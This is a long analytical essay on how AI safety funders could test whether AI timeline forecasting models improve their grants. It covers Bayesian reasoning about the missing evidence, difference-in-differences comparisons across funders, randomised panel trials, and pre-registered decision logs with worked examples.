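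Some people in the field publish criticism despite these incentives. Rosenberg listed several weaknesses in his own institute's research, including that its experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI progress. The Swift Centre's director was harsher, writing that funders had put tens of millions of dollars into platforms and reports that practically no decision-maker reads. He said that most of the officials he asked about the reports laughed and said they didn't have time. But he was also arguing for more of the practical work that his centre does. He recalled that the Bank of England and a training team covering 50,000 British officials had both wanted forecasting workshops, but he couldn't get anyone to fund them. Someone in his position can publish that complaint much more easily than a finding that the workshops made no difference.

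### Forecasts that nobody uses

The strongest evidence of resistance comes from the founder of Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, which run prediction markets inside organisations. The founder has sold forecasting for twenty years and has worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think-tanks. According to the founder, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior leaders didn't use the predictions, and never because the predictions weren't accurate enough. Organisations ignored strikingly accurate forecasts about product demand, launch dates and budget overruns because, in the founder's view, acting on them would have required someone to admit a mistake or give up some authority or control.

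This is a lot of experience, and it covers ordinary business questions whose answers were known soon enough to check. But it is one vendor's account, and a vendor has a reason to blame the customer instead of the product. The founder didn't report how many of the 150 had ignored a good forecast. Some of those forecasts may also have had no decision value. If a product will launch late whatever the manager does, an accurate forecast of the delay doesn't improve the launch, although it might help the sales team.

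Resistance also doesn't explain every case. The Swift Centre's director reports that effective altruist organisations struggle to use forecasting in their own decisions, even though they champion it. Their leaders probably feel less threatened by forecasts than most executives do. The director also notes that the British government closed its internal forecasting market and that a US intelligence agency ended its own. Officials may have disliked the markets' predictions, but they may also have found them unhelpful.

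Some users have good reason to ignore a forecast because their plan would be the same anyway. In a comment on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a hypothetical analyst insists that a risk is exactly 27.45%, while the decision-maker only wants to know how to halve it. 80,000 Hours did something somewhat similar when it pushed back its expected date for AGI but kept its strategy. This explanation is convincing for choices such as basic safety research, but not for a funder's rate of spending.

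Abramovitch thinks the simplest explanation is that forecasting isn't very useful. He noted that people adopted AI chatbots extremely quickly with hardly any marketing, and argued that investors should avoid a start-up that says it only needs better marketing. A reader replied that seat belts and childproof medicine caps were beneficial too, but people didn't use them widely until campaigners pushed hard for them. Slow adoption doesn't prove a product useless, but researchers could count the injuries that seat belts prevented, and nobody has comparable figures for the benefits of forecasts. Vivalt knew of no randomised trial of forecasts' impact on organisations, though she is working on one.

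There are few measurements of how formal decision analysis affects ordinary companies, either. Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) quotes the writer Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-founded Rosenberg's institute, as observing that corporations and governments spend staggering amounts on forecasts but little or nothing on analysing their accuracy. A company that doesn't know whether its forecasts came true can hardly know whether they improved its decisions. Companies learn their profits every year, which is much faster feedback than an AI safety funder gets, but they seldom know what the default choice would have earned. So the lack of evidence for AI models partly reflects a lack of evidence about decision aids in general, and it would be unfair to blame it on AI forecasters alone.

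### What the silence proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI forecasting models improve decisions. For the reasons above, a convincing public record might be missing with probability 0.7 even if the models help. If they don't help, it would be missing with probability 0.95, which leaves a small chance that somebody produces a convincing record by luck or error. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the models help, given that there is no record, is

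(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.35 / 0.825 ≈ 42%

The lack of evidence therefore counts against the models, but only slightly. The inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the first, the chance that a helpful model leaves no record. This table varies that chance and keeps the 0.95 fixed.

| Chance of no record if the models help | Chance that they help, given no record |
|---|---|
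| 0.9 | 49% |
| 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 24% |

The lack of published evidence that these models improve decisions is only weak evidence that they are useless, because hardly anyone writes down what they would have chosen without the models. It would be fairly strong evidence if every funder kept good records and published them.

Funders mostly fail to produce records for the same reasons, so ten who all neglect to record their defaults provide little more evidence than one. If their reasons were unrelated, repeating the calculation ten times would reduce the 50% to less than 5%.

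With the same inputs, one convincing record would raise the chance that the models help from 50% to 86%, because such a record is six times as likely to exist if they help (0.3) as if they don't (0.05). A citation or a grateful user's anecdote would raise it much less, because a useless but persuasive model can produce those too.

The drop from 50% to 42% should change a funder's decision only if the minimum probability it requires is between those two figures. A funder that would pay for a model with a one-in-five chance of helping should still pay. Abramovitch has a much higher standard because he compares each grant with the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a child's life, and he might have refused even at 50%.

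His strongest evidence, the $100 million already spent, also doesn't directly show what the next grant would achieve. One of his critics gave the example of a programme that has cost $100 million and produced only $10 million of value. If another $10 million would raise the total value to $30 million, a funder should pay it, because the new grant would return twice its cost even though the programme overall has lost money. Past failure makes such a return less likely, but nobody in the dispute had an estimate of what the next $10 million would achieve.

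## What could a comparison between funders show?

Researchers who can't find good records inside one funder might compare several, setting those that rely on forecasting models against those that don't. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. A researcher picks the date on which a major model appeared, scores both groups' grants before and after it, and calculates

effect of the model = users' improvement − non-users' improvement

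Subtracting one group's improvement from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a better supply of applicants. The result is correct only if the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the model. The researcher also has to know which funders use models and how to score a grant, and AI safety funders publish little about either.

### What the funders disclose

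Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, collects figures on thirteen funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table covers four of them that were active before 2025. The amounts for Coefficient Giving come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety, security and building up the field.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | How it chooses grants | Stated use of a timeline or risk model |
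|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected | Staff investigate and weigh published criteria "holistically" | Cites shorter timelines but names no model |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41M | $35M | $64M | Evaluators estimate the value of each extra dollar to each applicant, and software divides the money | None known |
| Longview Philanthropy | Less than half of 2025 | Over $60M | $200M target | Staff advise donors and attach numerical predictions to the grants they recommend | None known |
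| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6M | $1.2M | Closed in August | Managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those above a threshold | None known |

Coefficient Giving comes closest to being a user of forecasting models, but its leaders mostly credit other evidence. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking attributes a change in personal AI timelines to rapid progress, AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue and everyday use of AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites measurements by METR and Epoch AI. It reports that Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who built three of the best-known models, all left in 2025. The foundation's AI safety spending more than doubled that year, so a researcher who classed it as a user would have to decide whether it still was one after they left.

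The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, is hard to classify for a different reason. In 2025 it recommended about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, but that doesn't show whether it uses the project's model to choose other grants.

Government programmes add little to a comparison between funders. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and several philanthropies, so it can't be classified by a single view of AI timelines. AI Forge, run by two US science agencies, makes awards of about $1.5 million to universities. Neither programme is known to use a timeline model.

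The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that ran out of money in 2025 after these funders turned it down, argued that the largest of them have no written scoring rubrics for most AI governance grants. He sent them drafts and reported that their corrections didn't affect his main point. Some of their staff more or less agreed with him. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that of course it had no formal criteria, and doubted that any well-functioning fund did. The fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another grantmaker had once suggested comparing projects by how many millionths of a catastrophe they would prevent per dollar, but later decided such estimates were too hard to get right. A third worried that grantees would game any published target, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

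The complaint comes from a disappointed applicant and is slightly overstated, since Coefficient Giving publishes criteria and the Long-Term Future Fund assigned scores. But a score of +3 means little to an outsider if nobody has written down what earns it. The same critic previously ran grant competitions for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. AI safety funders have few results that are as easy to count.

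### Why the simple comparison misleads

Without a measure of quality, a researcher might compare spending instead. Suppose the event is the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025, Coefficient Giving is the user, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the non-user. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient's spending rose by $183 million and the other fund's fell by $6 million. The estimated effect of *AI 2027* under this method is the difference between those changes, or $189 million in extra grants.

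Hardly any of that is believable. According to Coefficient Giving, its technical team saw in early 2025 that better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, and that the field mainly lacked money and people. The team didn't need a scenario to persuade it to ask for proposals, and that request helped raise its grants from $46 million to $157 million.

Funders also have more to give when AI companies do well. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is on course to increase its AI safety grants about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. But its support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on global health, has grown even faster. It directed $87 million to them in 2024, and in July 2026 it raised that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. A researcher who used global health as the comparison group would conclude that something had held AI grants back.

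Global health is an imperfect comparison, though. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that AI wealth and short timelines both contributed to the gift, because Coefficient expects much of its future money to depend on "extremely volatile assets" and believes AI could transform global health. One reader had assumed the gift was a response to cuts in US foreign aid. If timelines did affect the health budget, subtracting its growth would remove part of the effect the researcher was trying to measure.

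Funders also share people and money, so those who never open a model may still act on it:

- Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.
- Cotra advises the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, another funder.
- Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Both now do so for Lightcone Commons, a platform that several donors share, alongside Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.
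- Coefficient's staff recommend grants to dozens of other donors.

If a model improves its users' grants and non-users get half of that improvement second-hand, the comparison will show only half of the true effect. If non-users get all of it, the comparison will show no effect, even if the model is very useful.

The two groups probably differ in other ways too. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on twelve part-time evaluators in 2026. A foundation with time to study a timeline model also has time to interview applicants, and its grants may be better because of the interviews rather than the model. Comparing each funder with its own past removes the effect of a constant staffing advantage, but not of one that grows as the funder hires.

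Shared shocks don't cancel out if they affect funders differently. FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release affected the whole field, but only a funder with spare money and staff could respond with emergency grants. Other shocks affect only one funder. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers partly blamed its closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. In a data set, the fund would look like one that didn't use forecasting models and failed.

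Even evaluators who look at the same applications can disagree widely about which are good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the recommendations of three panels. One considered the fund's goals in general, one emphasised freedom, and one emphasised fairness.

| Applicant | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
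| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $0 | $195,000 |

The panels had different aims and budgets, so some of the disagreement is intentional. But the choice of panel would heavily affect whether a $1.5 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counted as a success for a forecasting model.

### Too few funders

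Suppose a researcher solved all these problems and ranked six funders, three that use models and three that don't, by the quality of their grants. If models made no difference, any three funders would be equally likely to take the top three places. There are 20 ways to choose three funders from six, so the three users would all beat the three non-users by luck one time in 20. With four of each, the chance would be one in 70.

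The largest feasible comparison is about four funders that use the models against four that don't, because only eight funders in Manifund's table have a figure above zero for 2025. If the best non-user ranks just above the worst user, the probability of getting a result at least that favourable to the models by chance doubles, to one in 35 with eight funders and one in 10 with six.

Those odds treat every funder as a separate case, which is doubtful given their shared donors and advisers. They also give a fund that distributes $1.2 million the same weight as Coefficient Giving, which accounts for roughly 70% of the eight funders' total. Weighting the funders by money would make the comparison close to a study of a single foundation. A comparison between funders could therefore suggest that models matter but couldn't settle the question.

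### Experiments inside one funder

A single funder can run a better comparison by choosing at random which reviewers see the model. The two groups will otherwise differ only by chance, and they will work with the same budget in the same year. Here are three ways to do it.

| Design | What the funder randomises | What researchers measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels | Which reviewers see the model | How far the panels' choices differ on the same proposals | They differ no more than two panels that both work without the model |
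| Staggered release | The order in which programme teams receive the model | Each team's new grants before and after its release date | Grants don't change when the model arrives, or change just as much in teams still waiting for it |
| Blind judging | Which of the disputed proposals get money | Scores from assessors who don't know which panel chose each project | Projects chosen with the model score no higher than the others |

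The first two designs can show that the model changed choices. Only blind judging can show that it improved them.

#### Two panels

The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* describes a small step in this direction. In 2023 the federation and the forecasting platform Metaculus recruited 20 experts to each review one of five life science proposals. The reviewers estimated the chance that two milestones in each proposal would succeed, and the scientific and social impact if they did. The organisers combined these estimates into an expected value. Two-thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing, leaving aside complaints about the proposals themselves.

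The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether forecasting would have changed any grants. The federation suggests that a US science agency could add forecasts to some of its ordinary reviews, make its decisions as usual, and afterwards work out which proposals it would have funded based on the forecasts. This would be cheap and wouldn't disadvantage any applicant. But the same reviewers would supply both the forecasts and the ordinary scores, and forecasting could change how they score, a problem that separate panels would avoid.

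To test a timeline model, the funder should randomise reviewers rather than proposals, because a reviewer who has just read that AI may automate research by 2028 can't forget it before turning to the next application. Most AI safety reviewers will already know the published forecasts, so the trial should use an update that nobody outside the modelling team has seen.

A third panel would make the test much more informative. A funder could run a new update of the model with two sets of settings whose median dates are years apart, like Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then give one version to each of two panels and no forecast to the third. If the first two panels choose the same grants and the third chooses different ones, the reviewers are reacting to being given a model rather than to the dates it forecasts.

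The funder could also vary the uncertainty by giving two panels forecasts with the same median date but a much wider range for one panel. *How Do Policymakers Update*, a study of how officials react to evidence, warns that people who ignore confidence intervals will treat precise and imprecise results alike. A panel that ignores the range in an AI timeline forecast won't hedge more when the range is wider.

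The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has much of the structure needed for this comparison. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* states that all three of its panels evaluate every application that is guaranteed eligible. But the panels have different aims, so a fair test would have to divide the six evaluators on the main panel. Six people can be split into three with the model and three without it in only 20 ways, so the one-in-20 problem applies here too. Repeating the trial in a second round would give 400 possible combinations.

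Lightcone Commons may be a better place to start. It has confirmed fifteen evaluators, and there are 6,435 ways to choose seven of them to see a model. It also hopes to hold a round every month, so it could repeat the trial quickly. But several evaluators, including Yudkowsky, have argued about AI timelines in public for years and may not respond to any model.

#### Staggered release

A large foundation could give a model to its programme teams one at a time, in random order. Every team eventually gets the model, which should make the trial easier to accept. If four teams each change their grants just after receiving it, and not before, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the teams could have received it in 24 different orders.

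Coefficient Giving would be a natural candidate for this comparison. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, so the foundation could randomise individual grantmakers as well as whole teams. It also decides quickly, so a change in its choices could show up within months. For example, it approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. But it has a team that plans for short timelines, and colleagues still waiting for the model would probably hear about it from that team.

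Having hundreds of grants to study helps less than one might expect, because grants made by the same person tend to be alike. If each person makes m grants and the correlation between them is ρ, then n grants carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 grants from ten people and a correlation of 0.2, that is 200/4.8, or about 42. Adding grantmakers would help more than adding grants, but they are scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, expects a new one at Coefficient to move over $30 million in the first year. At that rate, making one person wait six months for the model affects about $15 million in grants. This is a loss if the model is good and a lucky escape if it's bad, and the foundation can't know which before running the trial.

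Experimenting with smaller grants would be less risky. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000, and in September it took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. Whether to pay for someone's long retraining depends directly on how soon AI will arrive. A trial at BlueDot could show whether a timeline changes such decisions, though not whether it would change a $160 million grant to a research organisation.

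#### Blind judging

Testing whether the changed choices were better requires comparing project results, but unfunded projects have none. The funder can get around this by focusing on the proposals that only one panel chose, since those that both would fund can't show whether the model improved the choices. The funder could pay for a randomly selected half of each panel's picks from this group and ask assessors to score the projects a year or two later. If the funder has no idea which panel is right, choosing at random should do little to lower the expected quality of the funded projects.

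The assessors shouldn't know which panel chose a project, but they may guess from its length. A panel that has just read a short timeline will probably favour six-month projects, and an assessor who shares the panel's view of the future may give those projects higher scores for being short. Scoring each project separately, by criteria the funder wrote down before the trial, would reduce this problem.

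The funder should also average several assessors' scores rather than rely on one confident specialist. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined predictions about the results of 100 research projects. The average prediction was quite informative, but forecasters with expertise in the field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Judging a finished project is a different task, though similar weaknesses seem likely.

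The main obstacle is having too few projects to compare. Suppose assessors compare 20 pairs, each with one project that only the model's panel chose and one that only the other panel chose. If the model doesn't help, its panel will still win 15 or more of the 20 about 2% of the time, so 15 wins would be reasonable evidence that it does. But if the model's panel makes the better choice in 60% of such pairs, it will reach 15 wins only about one time in eight, so the trial would usually miss an improvement that many funders would gladly pay for. Detecting that improvement four times out of five would take about 150 pairs, which would probably require several funders to pool their results or one funder to repeat the trial over several years.

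### Trials under way

No AI safety funder is known to have run any of these experiments. Eva Vivalt's trial of how forecasts affect organisations would be the most relevant, but neither its design nor its results appear to be public yet.

*Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) describes the registered trial closest to such a comparison. The experiment, which was due to run until March 2026, tests whether reviewers who work on a proposal's exact topic predict its results better than others in the same field. Funding agencies usually prefer the specialists, so the answer could change whom they appoint. But the experiment doesn't test whether a funder that receives the predictions chooses better projects.

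## What should be recorded before a decision is made?

A funder can start collecting evidence before anyone organises a trial by keeping a decision log, a dated record of what the funder would do without the model, then the model's forecast, and then what the funder does. A log can't rule out other explanations as well as a randomised trial can, but it is cheap, and it can include large, rare choices that no funder would randomise.

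The date of the record matters because people who see the results first can choose what counts as success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, and null results became more common afterwards. Researchers also began registering their trials publicly in advance, which may explain part of the change. Later trials may also have tested weaker treatments.

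### One entry, field by field

The right-hand column shows an example entry for a hypothetical funder deciding whether to bring spending forward. The funder writes the first four rows on 4 January 2027, a week before looking at the model's output.

| Field | What to write | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The actions under serious consideration | Spend $10 million in 2027, or spend $25 million by bringing forward $15 million meant for the 2030s |
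| Default choice | What the funder would do without the model | Spend $10 million, as in the approved budget |
| Belief before seeing the model | The probability of the event that matters | 25% chance that AI can replace a leading AI company's human researchers by the end of 2029 |
| Switching point | The probability at which the best option changes, and how much weight the model will get | 40%, with two-thirds of the weight on the model and one-third on the earlier belief |
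| Model version and output | The version, whose settings it uses, what it assumes and what it gives | Version 3, lead modeller's settings, no deliberate slowdown: 55% |
| Choice made | The option taken, and the belief behind it | Spend $25 million, at a belief of 45% |
| Expected result | A forecast that will resolve soon, for both options | At least three AI companies use a test for hidden sabotage by June 2028: 60% with the extra spending, 20% without it |
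| Review date | When to check, and what would bring the check forward | 30 June 2028, or as soon as a corrected output falls below 47.5% |

The funder's staff worked out the switching point by comparing what $15 million would achieve now and later. They think that spending it in 2027 would do 3 units more good than waiting if the AI arrives by the end of 2029, and 2 units less if it arrives later. If p is the chance of the earlier arrival, the options are equally good when

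3p = 2(1 − p), so p = 40%

The staff don't fully trust the model, which is why they fixed its weight in advance:

new belief = (1/3 × 25%) + (2/3 × 55%) = 45%

This is above 40%, so the funder brings the money forward. By the same formula, any output below 47.5% would have left the budget unchanged. Because the staff have already written down the weight, they can't raise it afterwards to get the answer they want.

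Identifying a forecast takes the forecaster's choice of method and assumptions as well as the model's name. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project offered three ways of setting the date of its Automated Coder, based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons, and each forecaster weighted them differently. The team also admitted that it hadn't been clear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now assumes that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so a funder who expects a slowdown should lower the model's probability before comparing it with a switching point.

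### Changed choices and later citations

Suppose that in March 2027 the invented funder announces that it is spending faster and cites the model. The public sees the same announcement in each of these cases, but the log would differ:

- The default was $10 million and the output was 55%. The model changed the choice.
- The default was already $25 million. The funder would have spent the money anyway and added the citation later.
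- The default was $10 million but the output was 45%, which gives a new belief of about 38%. By the funder's own rule it should have kept the default, so something else changed its mind.
- The funder wrote nothing down before seeing the output. Nobody can tell which of the other cases applies.

An outsider needs some assurance that the first four rows were written first. The funder can email them to someone independent the day it writes them. If it wants to keep them private, it can publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Anyone who later sees the full entry can recalculate the code, which will differ if the funder has changed even one word.

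### Judging a result that is decades away

The funder may not know for decades whether spending faster was right, so it needs evidence sooner. By June 2028 it will know whether three AI companies use the test. It can learn little from one result, but with many recorded forecasts it can check whether they are calibrated.

The 20% forecast for the default will never resolve, because the funder didn't take that option. But in other entries the funder will keep its default, and those forecasts will resolve. If they prove too low, the funder has been underestimating its defaults and so overestimating the model's benefit. This check is imperfect, since the decisions the model changes may differ from those it doesn't.

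An intermediate outcome can also be a poor guide to the final one, since three companies might adopt a test that catches nothing. So the funder should also ask independent reviewers to compare the two plans. The reviewers would see both budgets as they stood in January 2027 and a summary of AI developments since then, but they wouldn't know which plan the funder followed or how its projects turned out. A changed choice would count as a success if most reviewers preferred it to the default.

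One reason to hide the projects' results is that people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored diagnostic decisions in ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence about what happened to the patient. Decisions scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 when they ended well and 5.25 when they ended badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, found the same kind of bias.

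AI safety is a small field, so some reviewers will recognise the funder and remember what it did. The funder can check for this by asking the reviewers to guess which plan it followed. If they are right much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind.

When modellers correct an error, the funder should recalculate every entry that relied on the faulty version. If the correction lowers the output from 55% to 50%, the invented funder's belief falls to about 42% and its choice doesn't change. A correction as large as the one to the *AI 2027* model in 2025, from 55% to 30%, would lower the belief to 28%, so the funder would have kept its default. The log should keep both the original and corrected calculations. The funder should use the original to judge whether that version of the model helped, since it acted on that calculation. The corrected calculation is more relevant to whether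 to trust the corrected model next time.

### How many decisions it takes

If the model is useless, reviewers should prefer the changed choice about 50% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 65%. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50%, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the funder needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85

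changed choices. (The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.) Decisions that stay the same don't count towards the 85, so if the model changes one decision in five, the funder has to log about 425.

| How often the changed choice is better | Changed choices needed | Decisions to log if one in five changes | Decisions to log if one in ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 425 | 850 |
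| 70% | 47 | 235 | 470 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 | 200 |

A large foundation does make this many decisions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports 2,850 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had attached to their grants by March 2022. Each grant write-up contained three to eight predictions, which implies roughly 350 to 950 write-ups in about six years. But many of those grants, such as those for cage-free hens, had nothing to do with AI, so a timeline model could hardly have changed them.

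A funder would need to log even more decisions if some reviews were never done. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, staff had scored only 743 (55%) as true or false. If a funder reviewed the same share of its changed choices, it would have to log about 770 decisions instead of 425. The reviewed decisions might also be unrepresentative, because staff could have skipped the ones that embarrassed them.

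Choices that depend on the same model update also tend to succeed or fail together, as do grants made by the same person. If results within an update have a correlation of 0.2, ten updates can't provide more information than 50 independent choices (10/0.2), however many grants they affect. With four updates a year, a single funder would need more than four years to reach the equivalent of 85 independent choices. Several funders could get an answer sooner by using different models and pooling their logs.

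### What existing records leave out

Some organisations already keep parts of a decision log.

| Record | Default choice | Switching point | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts | None | None | Usually the person who made the forecast |
| GiveWell's reviews of past grants | A common benchmark, cash transfers | A cost-effectiveness threshold | GiveWell |
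| The FTX Future Fund's 2022 prize | None | Probabilities that would change its thinking | Nobody, because the fund collapsed |
| The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* | None, since it covers no decision | None | The forecasters |

Open Philanthropy began experimenting with numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. The form that Prieto reproduces has columns for a probability, an event, a deadline, a score and comments. Prieto hoped the practice would help staff predict what happens "if we make one grant vs. another", but the form covers only the grant they were recommending.

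The forecasts were somewhat better than chance, with an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Staff made most of them in seconds or minutes, so it seems that keeping a log would take little staff time. But working out a switching point takes longer than making a quick guess about a grantee's hiring.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, found that setting a review date doesn't guarantee a review. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. For one forecast, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 a safe-water programme would look at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but it didn't have enough new data by then to update its estimate. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimate how long things take. A log entry should therefore name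 the data needed for the review and the person who will do it.

GiveWell has since re-estimated what some of its grants achieved. Its *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* estimates that a $17 million grant for vaccination incentives in Nigeria averted about 7,900 deaths instead of the expected 4,300, mainly because the cost per child fell from about $40 to about $20. A grant for vitamin A supplements averted an estimated 450 deaths instead of the expected 2,200. Nobody can count the children who would have died, so GiveWell measured observable factors such as costs and coverage, then recalculated. An AI safety funder could take a similar approach, though it has no comparable evidence linking its intermediate outcomes to lives saved.

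These reviews compare each grant with GiveWell's original expectations and with cash transfers. A grant can beat both and still be worse than the one GiveWell would otherwise have made.

The vitamin A review includes something close to a complete entry. In 2022 GiveWell's new estimates for individual Nigerian states put two of them below its funding threshold, and the charity left both shortly after starting work there. The default was to stay, the switching point was the funding threshold, and the model changed the decision. GiveWell now thinks the quick exits may have strained relations with the state governments and contributed to falling coverage, and it plans to be more careful about reacting to noisy estimates. A funder that changes course with every update to an AI timeline could have the same problem.

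Twelve days after publishing the reviews, GiveWell discovered that it had underestimated the deaths averted by its $120 million of funding for the vaccination programme. It raised the estimate from about 27,000 to about 45,000 and published both figures with an explanation, as a funder should when it rescores a log. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* reports that the organisation expanded this kind of review for selected grants in 2025.

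The FTX Future Fund came closest to publishing switching points for AI. In September 2022 it offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved one of its probabilities past a stated threshold. For example, it put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, with thresholds of 10% and 45%. It put the chance that humanity would lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, at 15%, with thresholds of 7% and 35%. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either probability below 3% or above 75%. The fund expected that correcting a major mistake would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, but it didn't specify which grants it would start or stop at each threshold.

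The prize also rewarded persuasion, since an entrant who moved the judges' probability in the wrong direction would have earned as much as one who moved it in the right one. The fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters to check its judgments, but the panel could only add prizes that the fund had refused, so it could not correct judges who were too easily convinced. After FTX went bankrupt, Nick Beckstead, who had supplied the starting probabilities, wrote that the fund would probably never pay the prizes.

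An entry should also fix the scoring method, as the AI Futures Project's grading shows. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace of progress in 2025 at 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a good reason to use categories, since seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, but outsiders can't tell whether they chose the method before seeing the results. The choice matters because the AI Futures Project calculated in August 2026 that a pace of 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% would bring it in early 2028.

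### Triggers and conditional questions

A review in June 2028 would come too late if the outlook changed sharply in 2027. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for an earlier review, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. The right trigger depends on the decision. They think security measures should take effect when a model first demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if no one can buy the model yet. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided the government has already built the programmes it will need.

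But they warn against using such events to trigger an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them.

This caution makes sense for a government, which may need to pass a law in response. A funder controls its own budget and can change its spending again the following year, so it can commit more firmly. As a compromise, the funder could agree to write a new log entry within a month of the trigger, even if it then keeps its old choice. Outsiders with access to the log could see how often the funder reconsidered and what it decided.

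The funder should also ask conditional questions. The invented entry, for example, includes forecasts of the same event with and without the extra spending, and the 40-point difference between the two is more useful to the funder than either number alone. Rosenberg, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that conditional forecasts about policies are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, though he says the field has not yet solved the problem of fitting them to what decision-makers need. He also expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which would make it practical to commission them for every option in a log.

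Conditional forecasts can mislead people who read them as estimates of cause and effect. For example, governments are more likely to impose a moratorium on AI if AI already looks dangerous. A forecaster might therefore correctly give a higher chance of catastrophe in worlds with a moratorium, even if the moratorium reduces the danger. To avoid this, forecasters should estimate what would happen if the decision-maker chose the option by tossing a coin.

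### Cost, gaming and secrecy

If each entry takes an hour, 425 entries take one person about eleven weeks. Three reviewers who each spend two hours on each of 85 changed choices would add 510 hours. This is little work for a foundation that moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but too much for a programme that mostly makes grants of a few thousand dollars. A funder can save time by logging only the decisions that a plausible model output could change, as long as it selects them before it sees the output.

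A funder that wants credit for using a model could write down a foolish default and then improve on it. Taking the default from an approved budget makes this harder. The funder could also withhold the model's output from a few randomly chosen decisions and check whether staff follow the default they recorded.

Staff may also write the log to justify a choice they have already made. Someone who wants to spend faster and has seen an output of 55% can set the switching point at 40%. To prevent this, the funder should complete the first four rows before the next update comes out. It should also compare entries over time, because a switching point that moves from 40% to 60% between two similar decisions needs an explanation.

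The log has to be compulsory for a defined group of decisions, such as all grants above $1 million. Open Philanthropy's prediction section was optional, and Prieto warned that staff might choose events that were easy to predict or score ambiguous results in their own favour. Someone other than the grantmaker should do the scoring.

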